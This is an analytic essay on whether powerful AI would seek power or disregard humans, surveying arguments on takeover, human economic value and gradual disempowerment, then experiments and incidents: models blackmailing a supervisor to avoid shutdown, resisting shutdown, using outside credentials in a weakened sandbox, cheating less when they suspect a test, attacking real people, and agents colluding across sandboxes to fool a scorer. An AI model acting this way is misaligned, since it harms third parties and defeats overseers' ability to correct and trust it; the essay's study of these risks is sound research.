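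One of the safer futures Grace described in 2022 is now out of date. In it, most demand was for programs like the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. Companies now run AI agents that work towards a goal for hours. Grace's main point still holds, because these agents may ignore most of the ways they could gain power.

### Why long tasks make power more useful

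Carlsmith's argument applies to systems that make plans and understand the world well enough to see how power would help. According to a passage Tarsney quotes, power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition", so a system that pursues the wrong objectives will generally have an incentive to gain and keep it. The incentive is stronger for longer tasks, because power takes time to get and its benefits come later.

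An agent that does one unit of work a day could spend two days getting access to more computers and then work twice as fast. This would be a mistake on a three-day job, because it would finish two units instead of three, but on a hundred-day job it would finish 196 instead of 100. An agent that plans well and cares about how much it finishes would therefore seek more computers for the longer job, even if no one gave it a desire for them.

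This is a good reply to the idea that AI would seek power only if it had strange goals. It also partly answers Grace, because a system that considers only a few familiar ways of doing things will often fail at long tasks. METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete have been doubling about every four months, and companies have reason to want this to continue.

Long tasks make extra computers more valuable to an agent, but it could get them by asking. Whether it asks, takes them without permission or makes do with what it has depends on how much weight it gives to rules and to other people. A company can limit the incentive to get more computers by giving the agent a fixed budget and a deadline, though this may make it less useful.

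### Training does not pick goals at random

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems show what would happen if nobody used judgement in choosing an AI system's goals, while people want to know what will happen when designers do use it. Turner and colleagues had themselves noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warned that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage seeking power.

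Thorstad compares this to meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. Someone could help her, but they could also rob, blackmail or murder her, so most ways of rearranging a decent person's values would favour a crime. Upbringing doesn't give every arrangement an equal chance, so the person isn't decent by luck. Training doesn't give every arrangement an equal chance either, so the three-in-four figure from the example with four end states doesn't estimate how many real systems would avoid shutdown.

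Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about right and wrong. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, and explained why. This is good evidence that it understood what was wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a long task, where breaking a smaller rule might help.

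Grace adds that the errors a trained system makes are usually small. An AI system that has learned from many photographs, for example, hardly ever draws a face without a nose. If AI learns human values as well as it learns faces, its values may be close enough to ours. Grace's main exception is a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the right values during training, because its real values could be almost anything.

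However, training can make power-seeking more likely than it would be with random goals, because it reinforces whatever behavior scores well. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests using keys. When it was then placed where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests. It had come to pursue keys for their own sake, although they were useful only for opening chests. If agents that obtain extra access or work around obstacles complete more of their training tasks, training could reinforce those habits in the same way. An agent could then seek power without first working out that power would help it achieve a final goal.

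Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems and fall far short of a desire to disempower humanity. He is right that they fall far short, and a model that can explain why keys matter is less likely to confuse them with chests. But an agent can know that its developers would object and still do what training has reinforced.

The theory therefore gives a fairly good reason to expect some AI agents to seek more access, money or compute than their tasks require, especially when the tasks are long and nothing in their training discourages it. It gives a much weaker reason to expect them to try to take control of humanity. To try that, an agent would have to care about results on a very large scale, give people almost no weight and see a realistic chance of success. None of these conditions follows from intelligence alone, though the orthogonality thesis doesn't rule any of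 them out.

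## Would a powerful AI that did not care about humans leave them alone?

How an indifferent AI treated people would depend on whether they had anything it could use and whether they could get in its way. Some writers expect such a system to ignore humanity almost entirely, while others expect it to kill everyone.

### The case for being ignored

In a 2015 essay, the software developer Zeljko Svedic argued that a superintelligence would probably leave people alone. He reasoned that it would have about as much interest in people as people have in ants, that its needs would differ from ours, and that space holds far more resources than Earth. The point about needs is reasonable. Machines don't eat, and the oxygen and water people need corrode machine parts, so Earth is not obviously a good home for them. Supporters of rapid AI development have since emphasized the point about space, arguing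 that the solar system is too big for superintelligences to bother with Earth.

A longer version of the argument comes from biology. When species with different goals share a territory, they rarely fight until one of them is gone. Some cooperate. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young unharmed, and the wolves don't attack the young, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents, which are easier prey. Others avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do, and most ignore each other, like people and plankton. Greater ability need not change this, because it may make a nuisance easier to avoid as well as easier to wipe out. If people could electrocute every jellyfish in the sea, they could probably also give each swimmer a device to deal with the one nearby.

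Counting peaceful pairs of species is misleading, though, because most of them want different things from different places. The relevant cases are those where a more capable species wants the land a weaker one lives on, and weaker species fare much worse in them. People had nothing against the animals of the rainforest when they cleared it. Being useful gives only limited protection. Farmers need bees to pollinate their crops, but by 2013 Oklahoma had lost half the bumblebee species that lived there in 1949.

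An AI that worked around the people living in a valley would lose the use of that land for as long as they stayed, whereas removing them would take effort only once. Better technology makes both options easier, but it also makes the valley more valuable, because the AI could do more with it.

### Using Earth as well as everything else

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the opposing case in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Soares argues that even if there is more energy elsewhere, the AI can take Earth's energy too. It would do so as long as this yielded more energy than it took to collect, much as someone with a good salary still cashes a small cheque.

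Soares recalled, without checking the figure, that burning all the living things on a square metre of land gives about as much energy as solar panels there could collect in ten days. If that is right, an AI would gain little energy by burning all life, but one that was indifferent to humans could still kill them for that small gain.

According to *On eating the Sun*, the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and the next star is 4.25 light-years away. All the asteroids together have only a few percent of the Moon's mass. So "space is big" is a weak reason to expect an AI to look elsewhere, because most of the nearby resources are in the Sun, which life on Earth needs to survive.

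Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares in a comment on the post that pollution was a more plausible danger than the loss of the Sun. If an AI built factories as fast as it could, their by-products might wreck the climate and kill a lot of people long before anything blocked the sunlight. This wouldn't require technology as exotic as a structure around the Sun.

Soares also thinks that an indifferent AI would see people as a threat. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a serious rival to the first. Soares argues that killing people sounds much easier than monitoring them forever while they try to evade it.

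For an AI that was already very powerful, this would not be much of a reason to kill people. One reader of the post pointed out that several AI guards for every person would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive. The AI could also confiscate the factories that make advanced chips, which would leave people alive but unable to build a rival. A weaker AI, still fighting for its position, might be unable to do either. It would have more to gain from killing people but would be less able to do so.

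### Sunlight and a billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky answered the argument about space in 2024 with a calculation. Earth has a radius R of about 6.4 million metres and is about 150 billion metres from the Sun (d). The share of the Sun's output that it intercepts is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at that distance:

πR² ÷ 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion

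Suppose a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere. The collectors would still give off heat as infrared light, but plants can't live on that. To keep plants alive, the AI would have to leave a gap facing Earth and give up 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's energy.

The same share of luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault would never miss $77, but a stranger who asked him for it shouldn't expect to get it. A low cost makes it easier to give something away, but it doesn't make the owner want to.

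Keeping only the people alive might take even less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though growing their food takes far more. Yudkowsky concludes that the size of the solar system hardly matters. An AI that cared about people could support them on a tiny fraction of its resources, but having more resources would not make an indifferent AI start to care.

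This argument is convincing for an AI that always wants more energy, but it doesn't apply to one that would be satisfied with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would settle for such a system. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. An easygoing AI might also build a more driven one because that was the easiest way to get its work done.

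But an AI that worked tirelessly to cure a disease might have no use for the Sun once it had succeeded. Still, a single AI with unlimited goals would be enough to put the sunlight at risk if nobody else could stop it.

### How much concern would be enough

If an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people, a very small amount of concern for them might be enough. Christiano guessed that killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Most of the loss from sparing people would come from delay. Keeping Earth livable would slow the AI's expansion into space, perhaps by a month, and distant galaxies keep moving out of reach as the universe expands.

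A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and Christiano thinks they would also spend more on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. So to argue that AI wouldn't spend even a trillionth of its resources on humans, one has to show that concern for them would make up less than a trillionth of what it cares about, or very close to nothing. It isn't enough to show that AI would care much less about people than people care about each other.

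Christiano's main evidence that such indifference is unlikely comes from humans. They are the only example so far of highly intelligent minds, and they give more than a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures, even though they evolved without anyone trying to make them kind. AI developers train their systems to imitate people and to appear kind, which could plausibly have a similar effect. One example is weak evidence about minds in general, but it makes it hard to conclude that an AI has almost no chance of being even slightly kind.

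Christiano still thought an AI takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people. He thought the most likely cause was a war between AI systems, in which a few days' lead could matter a great deal to each side despite making no difference to the total resources available. A weak system might also kill people to carry out a threat, or an AI might have a particular use for Earth, such as turning it into a data centre. He considered each of these three causes more likely than an AI killing people for their resources because it didn't care about them at all. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* likewise predicts that large fractions of humanity would die if misaligned AI took over, but describes extinction as unlikely.

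Soares replied that the post had been about a completely indifferent AI, and that giving an AI even a little concern for people would be almost as hard as aligning it fully. Soares accepted that an AI might well care slightly about something like humans, but expected it to replace humans with a version it preferred. People who care about nature might similarly redesign wild animals so that they no longer suffered, if they had the power. Soares also found it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, which most people would still call dying.

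Yudkowsky and Soares developed this reply on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that an AI that behaves nicely 95 percent of the time is not necessarily 95 percent nice, because it could have many reasons for behaving that way. In the chapter *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer illustrates how concern can go wrong. He imagines humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters to protect ants, and who end up farming anteaters and releasing them next to ant colonies so they can get that satisfaction more often.

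Christiano objected that ordinary kindness isn't so fragile. When people try to help a creature and it clearly hates what they are doing, they usually try something else. They don't need a complete theory of its welfare to see that it doesn't want to die. This seems right about people, and Soares partly accepted the objection, giving more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep people alive but change them in ways they would not have chosen.

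A more serious problem is that an AI with a small concern for humans wouldn't necessarily leave them a small share of the resources. Suppose an AI had to give up one galaxy out of a billion to spare Earth, and it valued humanity as much as half a galaxy. That is a huge amount of concern by human standards, but the AI would still take the galaxy. If it valued every galaxy equally, it would put each one to the use it valued most, rather than set aside a fraction of a galaxy for people in proportion to how much it cared. Small concern protects people only if the AI gets less and less out of each extra galaxy, as most people do with money, or if it treats not killing people as a rule it won't break for any amount of resources.

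So the sunlight argument refutes the claim that an AI would spare people just because it had enough resources to do so, but it doesn't show that they would die. Whether they would die depends on whether training leaves an AI with any concern for people and whether its other goals could outweigh that concern.

### What people could sell

People might also survive by being useful enough for an AI to trade with. The usual objection is that humans are far more powerful than ants and don't trade with them, so a superintelligence would not trade with humans. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) worked out what ants would want in return for their work.

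Ants could sweep a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and Grace allowed $5 to make the job more attractive than foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a small carcass, and the cafeteria floor probably collects less than 50 grams of crumbs. Ants would have an even bigger advantage inside pipes or on the outside of skyscrapers.

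Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. If they could, even "leave the house and we won't kill you" would be a useful deal for both sides. An AI could talk to people, so the ant analogy doesn't show that it wouldn't trade with them. But the analogy may also understate the risk to people, because ants can do many things that humans can't, and Grace concedes that people may eventually have no such skills to offer an AI.

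The theory of comparative advantage seems to solve this problem, because it shows that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example using the energy needed to make two products:

| | One hamburger | One cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

The person makes a cat video and trades it for two of the AI's hamburgers. The person uses 10,000 joules to get two hamburgers instead of 20,000, and the AI uses 10 joules to get a video instead of 20. Both gain, although the AI is 500 times as efficient at making videos and 2,000 times as efficient at making hamburgers.

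But the AI would never give more than 20 joules' worth of goods for a video, because it could make one itself with that much energy. If the person had to buy energy at the same price as the AI, each video would take 10,000 joules to make and earn at most 20. The person would do better to stop working, but would starve either way.

The AI could also take the person's 10,000 joules and make 500 videos. That would gain it a thousand times as much energy as the 10 joules it saves by trading. *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the theorem compares trading with being left alone. It doesn't rule out that one side could do better still by killing the other and taking its property.

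*On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that, even without theft, comparative advantage determines who should do which job, not what the job pays. Horses could still pull carts after cars and tractors arrived, but their work was often worth less than it cost to keep them. Since 1890, the number of horses has fallen by 40 percent worldwide and by 90 percent in Europe. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people enjoy having them around.

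Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* shows how this could happen to people. It uses a standard formula in which output depends on labour, capital and land, each raised to a power. Suppose the powers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and AI can do every job that people do. If AI increases the supply of labour a thousandfold and nothing else changes, wages fall to about a sixteenth of their old level. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages only halve, because the supply of land is still fixed. Better technology would then have to double productivity to restore wages.

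Technology might well improve by more than that, and Epoch AI finds it plausible that wages would rise for many years. But physical limits would eventually slow technological progress, while AI workers could keep multiplying. The article puts the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about pay. In this model, nobody earns more than the cost of having computers do the same work. But computing power is still valuable, so average wages end up higher than before AI could do everything, even as labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then provide less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

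The two results differ largely because Restrepo's model has no fixed supply of land. Epoch AI's version does, so a growing population of AI workers could bid up the price of land until people couldn't afford food. A fixed supply seems the more realistic assumption for a very large AI economy, although it may take a long time to matter.

Even if wages were low, people could avoid poverty by living on dividends or government benefits. But these depend on property rights and taxes, and an AI that did not care about humans would have no reason to respect either once it could safely ignore the courts.

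### An AI that still needs people

For now, an AI could not seek power while ignoring people. AI systems run on chips that people make, in buildings that people own, using electricity that people supply. Courts can order a company to shut a system down, and engineers can cut off its electricity. An AI that wanted more computers or money would have to earn, request or steal them from people, and in each case it would need to predict how people would react.

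An AI could pay close attention to people and still give their welfare no weight. A chess program accounts for every reply its opponent might make, but not for whether the opponent is enjoying the game. The claim that a power-seeking AI would ignore humans is therefore plausible only if "ignore" means not caring what happens to them, because any system that needs people's help or is vulnerable to their interference would have to take notice of them.

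This makes indifference hard to detect. While people control what an AI needs, it has good reasons to keep its promises and be helpful, whether or not it cares about humans. If AI gains power slowly, this period could last for decades, with many opportunities for compromise. A long record of good behaviour would be reassuring about the near future, but weaker evidence of how the AI would behave once it no longer needed anyone.

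An AI's dependence on humans would not protect everyone, either. Data centres need miners, chip engineers and power-station staff, but not eight billion people. People are also most dangerous to an AI while it depends on them, since they can still switch it off or build a competitor. Christiano worries about threats and killings during a takeover mainly in this period.

An intelligence explosion could shorten the period when AI depends on people, but probably not eliminate it. A software explosion on existing chips might, within a few months, produce a system far more intelligent than any human, but that system would still need people to repair its power lines and replace its broken parts. It could stop depending on people only once it had enough robots and factories to maintain and replace its own equipment.

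After that, people would matter much less as suppliers or as a threat, and Svedic's comparison with ants would begin to fit. But an AI with its own factories would also be better able to use the land and sunlight that people depend on. Indifference alone would keep people safe only if the AI were powerful enough not to need them but wanted so little that it never needed what they live on. Such an AI is possible, but being indifferent to people doesn't make an AI likely to be like this.

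### Losing influence without an explosion

People could survive all this and still lose control of their future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if current AI development soon leads to systems as capable as people, humanity will probably survive with a good quality of life but never regain power. AI systems that cared slightly about human welfare could provide that quality of life with a small share of their resources. They would keep nearly all the rest, and people would have no way to make them share more.

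*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence without any intelligence explosion or any AI system planning to take over. They say economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to keep them going. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. When people withdraw their labour or refuse to fight, those in charge usually have to listen.

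If AI does more of this work, people lose that leverage even if they keep all their legal rights. A strike does little harm to a company with hardly any human workers. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to invest in its citizens' education or health, a problem already seen in some countries that depend on oil revenue. Changes in one area can also make it harder to resist changes in another. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money lobbying for weaker rules, and AI systems that write much of the news can influence what voters think of those rules.

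This could happen without anyone wanting it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to a faster competitor, and a country that limits AI may fall behind its rivals. Each step can look sensible to the people who take it, even as the steps together make humans matter less and less. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually become irreversible, and that people might become unable to get even the resources they need to live.

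The argument's weak point is its assumption that nobody corrects the problem in the years it takes to develop. People own nearly all the capital today and write the laws, so they could tax AI companies or give every citizen shares in them. Democracies have also kept protecting people who can't work, such as many pensioners, although pensioners have votes and working relatives. But these remedies are much easier to introduce while governments still need their citizens, which is also when the loss of influence is hardest to see.

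## Experiments on power-seeking and regard for humans in current models

Researchers can test whether current models do harm to keep or gain power, and how those models choose between people and something else. They can't yet test an AI that no longer needs people, but the results may still be relevant because developers may well train more powerful systems in much the same way.

### Blackmail to avoid being replaced

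In 2025 Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", its term for a model choosing to do harm without anyone asking it to. Aengus Lynch and colleagues had 16 models from several developers handle email at an invented company. The emails let each model work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair, as Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the supervisor in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

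The researchers then varied the model's reasons for acting. Either a planned replacement or a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction was enough to produce blackmail. When they removed both, blackmail almost disappeared, so the models were not simply using any damaging information they found. Telling the models not to do such things lowered the rates, but not to zero.

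An obvious criticism is that the scenario was contrived. The emails contained little besides the threat and the secret, the deadline was hours away, and blackmail was almost the only way to stop the shutdown. A model trained on many thrillers might treat this as a story and write the expected next scene. A real victim could still be harmed, because a model with email access can send the message even if it is only playing a blackmailer. But the 96 percent rate can't be used to estimate how often blackmail would occur in an ordinary office. When Anthropic published the results, it said it knew of no such case in real use, according to extracts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

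Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tried to avoid contrived scenarios. They wrote 35 scenarios across seven industries, including finance, healthcare and law. In each, an agent doing two or three easy office tasks comes across a threat and a chance to respond by doing something wrong. Nothing in the scenario points these out or adds a deadline. Each threat is to one of the means on Bostrom's list, such as survival or resources.

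They ran each of ten models 25 times on every scenario, for 875 runs per model, and had GPT-5 mini judge the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62 percent of runs on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever did. Without the threat and the opportunity, misbehaviour again fell almost to zero.

The 62 percent figure covers much milder things than blackmail, such as gaming a performance measure or misleading a supervisor, but it is hard to attribute to a melodramatic script. The difference between models may be more important. If a threat to an agent's resources or survival were enough to make any capable agent misbehave, Sonnet 4.6 should have misbehaved too. How developers train their models seems to matter a great deal.

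Zhang and colleagues also checked whether each model's written reasoning identified the threat, identified the opportunity, recognised that taking the opportunity would be wrong, and gave a reason for the choice. Models sometimes did harm with one or more of these missing, so some of the bad behaviour may come from misunderstanding the situation rather than from a drive to survive. Every scenario also threatens the agent with a loss, so the benchmark tests how agents defend what they have and provides little evidence on whether they would try to gain more.

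Newer models seem to do better on the original test, but it is now a poor one. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario from the same study, in 48 runs total. The models clearly refused the espionage. A length limit cut off some of the blackmail answers, but those were also heading towards a refusal. The scenarios had been public for about a year by then, so the models may have met descriptions of them in training, and the paper calls for harder, less public scenarios.

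### Accepting shutdown

Thorstad regards an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues as the most comprehensive test of whether models resist shutdown. They asked 13 models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, each model received a warning that using the command again would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

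These models had instructions to finish the problems and no instruction to allow the shutdown, so they may just have been putting the task first. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent when the researchers added that it should comply even if this interrupted the task. It fell to 2 percent only when they said this instruction took priority over all others.

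Thorstad gives several reasons not to make too much of this resistance. No one would have been harmed if the model had kept running, the study used a single task, and most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were clarified came from one model. A team at Google DeepMind also eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining that they could comply by continuing to the next problem.

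The same team got the same result by telling the models that they should shut down because a more capable system was going to replace them. If the models had been trying to survive, this should have made them resist more. However, Schlatter and colleagues found that resistance depended on how strongly the prompt evoked self-preservation, so some wordings probably bring out a script about survival. A model that acts on such a script is dangerous even if it has no lasting wish to stay on, but its developers could fix the script more easily than a stable goal.

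Simpler tests are even harder to interpret. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a test in which a very small model has to choose between the words KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown situations. The paper warns that choosing KEEP does not show that the model has a motive to preserve itself. It also cites work by Potter and colleagues (2026) on models that act to preserve a different model. Self-preservation does not explain this behavior well, unless the other model is useful for the task.

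### From 39 percent to 3 percent in a weakened sandbox

A test by Anthropic comes closer to measuring whether agents reach for more power than they have. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment that should stop an agent from touching anything outside it. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and recorded how often its models used files or login credentials from outside. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, covers the release of the newest model in this comparison:

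| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside files or credentials |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 is very capable; according to Pogorelec, it rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in another test. Yet at least in this setting, it took much less unauthorised access than an older model from the same company. This is evidence against the idea that power-seeking must grow as models get more capable.

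It is weaker evidence that Anthropic has solved the problem. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic acknowledged makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic still rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that misalignment risk was low, but disputed the company's judgement on automated research.

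### How models trade off lives

None of these tests directly measures how much weight a model gives to people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by making models choose between many pairs of short descriptions of the world. They then looked for a single scale of value that would reproduce the choices. The choices of more capable models fitted such a scale better. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that models were developing values nobody had deliberately given them.

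Some of those values were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's.

The ratio of ten to one is less reliable than it sounds. The researchers got such ratios by fitting a curve in which each doubling of the number of people saved adds a constant amount to the value of saving them. If each doubling adds 1 point, a country whose people score 3.3 points higher gets an exchange rate of ten to one, because multiplying by ten takes about 3.3 doublings. But if the model hardly reacts to numbers, and each doubling adds only 0.1 points, a lead of 0.33 points produces the same ratio. A slight preference for one country can therefore look like contempt for another if the model, like people, is not very sensitive to the number of lives.

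The questions also forced a choice, so a model that valued all lives equally could not give that answer, and any consistent habit it used to break the tie would have looked like a preference. The answers had no consequences for the model, and they may not predict what it would do as an agent.

Even taken at face value, GPT-4o's choices in the trade between nationalities gave weight to both groups, though unfairly. A system indifferent to people would have no reason to prefer saving anyone. The result about GPT-4o's own wellbeing is more relevant to the second claim, since a system that put itself first could harm people to protect itself. But that result also depends on the model's answers to questions, in this case about a wellbeing it may not have.

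### A preference for text written by AI

A bias against people could also harm them without involving any judgement about their worth. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues showed models two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and the other by a language model, and asked the models to choose. When GPT-4 had written the AI version, the models picked it 89 percent of the time for consumer products and 78 percent for scientific papers.

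To check whether the models preferred the AI versions because they were better, Laurito and colleagues gave the same choices to human judges, who picked the AI version 36 percent of the time for products and 61 percent for papers. Quality might therefore explain part of the models' preference for the AI versions of papers, but on products the models and the people had opposite preferences. There were only 13 judges, though, and the researchers and their critics later debated the choice of judges and datasets in a published exchange.

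*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found no detectable tendency for GPT-4 to choose its own text more often than other models chose it. This is evidence against reading "AI-AI bias" as models favouring their own kind. Models seem to prefer a style they share, as one might expect if they learned from similar text and feedback.

This is very weak evidence about models' regard for human welfare, because comparing two advertisements doesn't require a model to consider who wrote them. The effect on people could still be serious if companies let AI agents do their buying or screen their job applicants. For example, a seller who writes her own descriptions may lose business to one who pays for an AI to write them.

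### When a model suspects a test

All these experiments assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute warned that several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

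Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during an automated audit to see whether it acted on the possibility that it was being tested, rather than only considering it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43 percent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

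*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an independent experimenter's rough attempt at that measurement for Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. On a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. On tasks where the cheating was less blatant, peralice found that Fable 5.2 overclaimed and exploited weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

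If suspicion also reduced Mythos 5.2's use of outside files in the sandbox test fivefold, the true rate would be about 15 percent instead of 3.1 percent. That is still far below the 39 percent for Mythos 5, so on this crude calculation the improvement is partly real. But cheating on a benchmark and leaving a sandbox are different enough that the factor for the sandbox test could easily be larger or smaller.

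A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also weaken the evidence from bad results, because a model that believes the supervisor in the emails is fictional may see no harm in blackmail. This did not seem to explain the blackmail in the 2025 study. Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in only 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. The runs were grouped by what the model said, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that the test understated how often Opus 4 would blackmail if it believed the situation was real.

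During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently concluded, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was strongest in Mythos 5.

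A model's belief that nobody is real can therefore be an excuse as well as an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that is careless about whether its victims exist will sometimes be wrong. No similar rule lets us treat good behaviour as important evidence of alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested.

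### Indifference or learned concern

A system that gave people no weight would take a harmful option whenever it was useful and safe for the system. Most of these models don't seem to behave that way. Sonnet 4.6 had a chance to do wrong in every AM-Bench scenario and almost never did. Mythos 5's bad excuses that its targets were imaginary are also evidence against pure indifference, because a system that cared nothing for them would not need excuses.

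These incidents are also evidence that the model's concern for people is not dependable, because it could state that real people would get hurt and still did not stop. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed such incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Its report on Mythos 5.1 describes a similar pattern in everyday use. Anthropic found misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored, and judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and monitoring can miss things, but its judgement fits the shutdown tests, where resistance mostly disappeared once the instructions were clear.

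Neither description fits current models well. They have learned a lot about what people object to and usually act on it, but they can disregard it when a task is unfinished. The experiments show little sign of models seeking power for its own sake. That is only partly reassuring, because an agent can also take extra access to finish a hard task and rationalize ignoring people's objections.

It is also unclear why the models behave well. A model that avoids harm because it values people would score the same on nearly all of these tests as one that avoids harm because training punished it. Telling them apart would require convincing the model that nobody was checking, which is hard to do with a model that suspects a test 96 percent of the time.

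## Incidents in which AI agents disregarded people or rules

Real incidents partly avoid this problem because nobody stages them to test a model's motives. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had attacked outside organisations during security tests. Investigators could read what many of these agents had written to themselves during the attacks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

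In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. The test's creators said 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898.

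According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an agent that had concluded its task was impossible realised on 8 July that it could leave notes for other agents in a service they all used to install software. Others found the notes within hours ("OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board"). By 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

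The agents quickly worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting the flaw. But they had read the paper describing the test, and believed that a scorer would read their logs and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so submitting the flags would have been enough to pass, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the scorer they expected.

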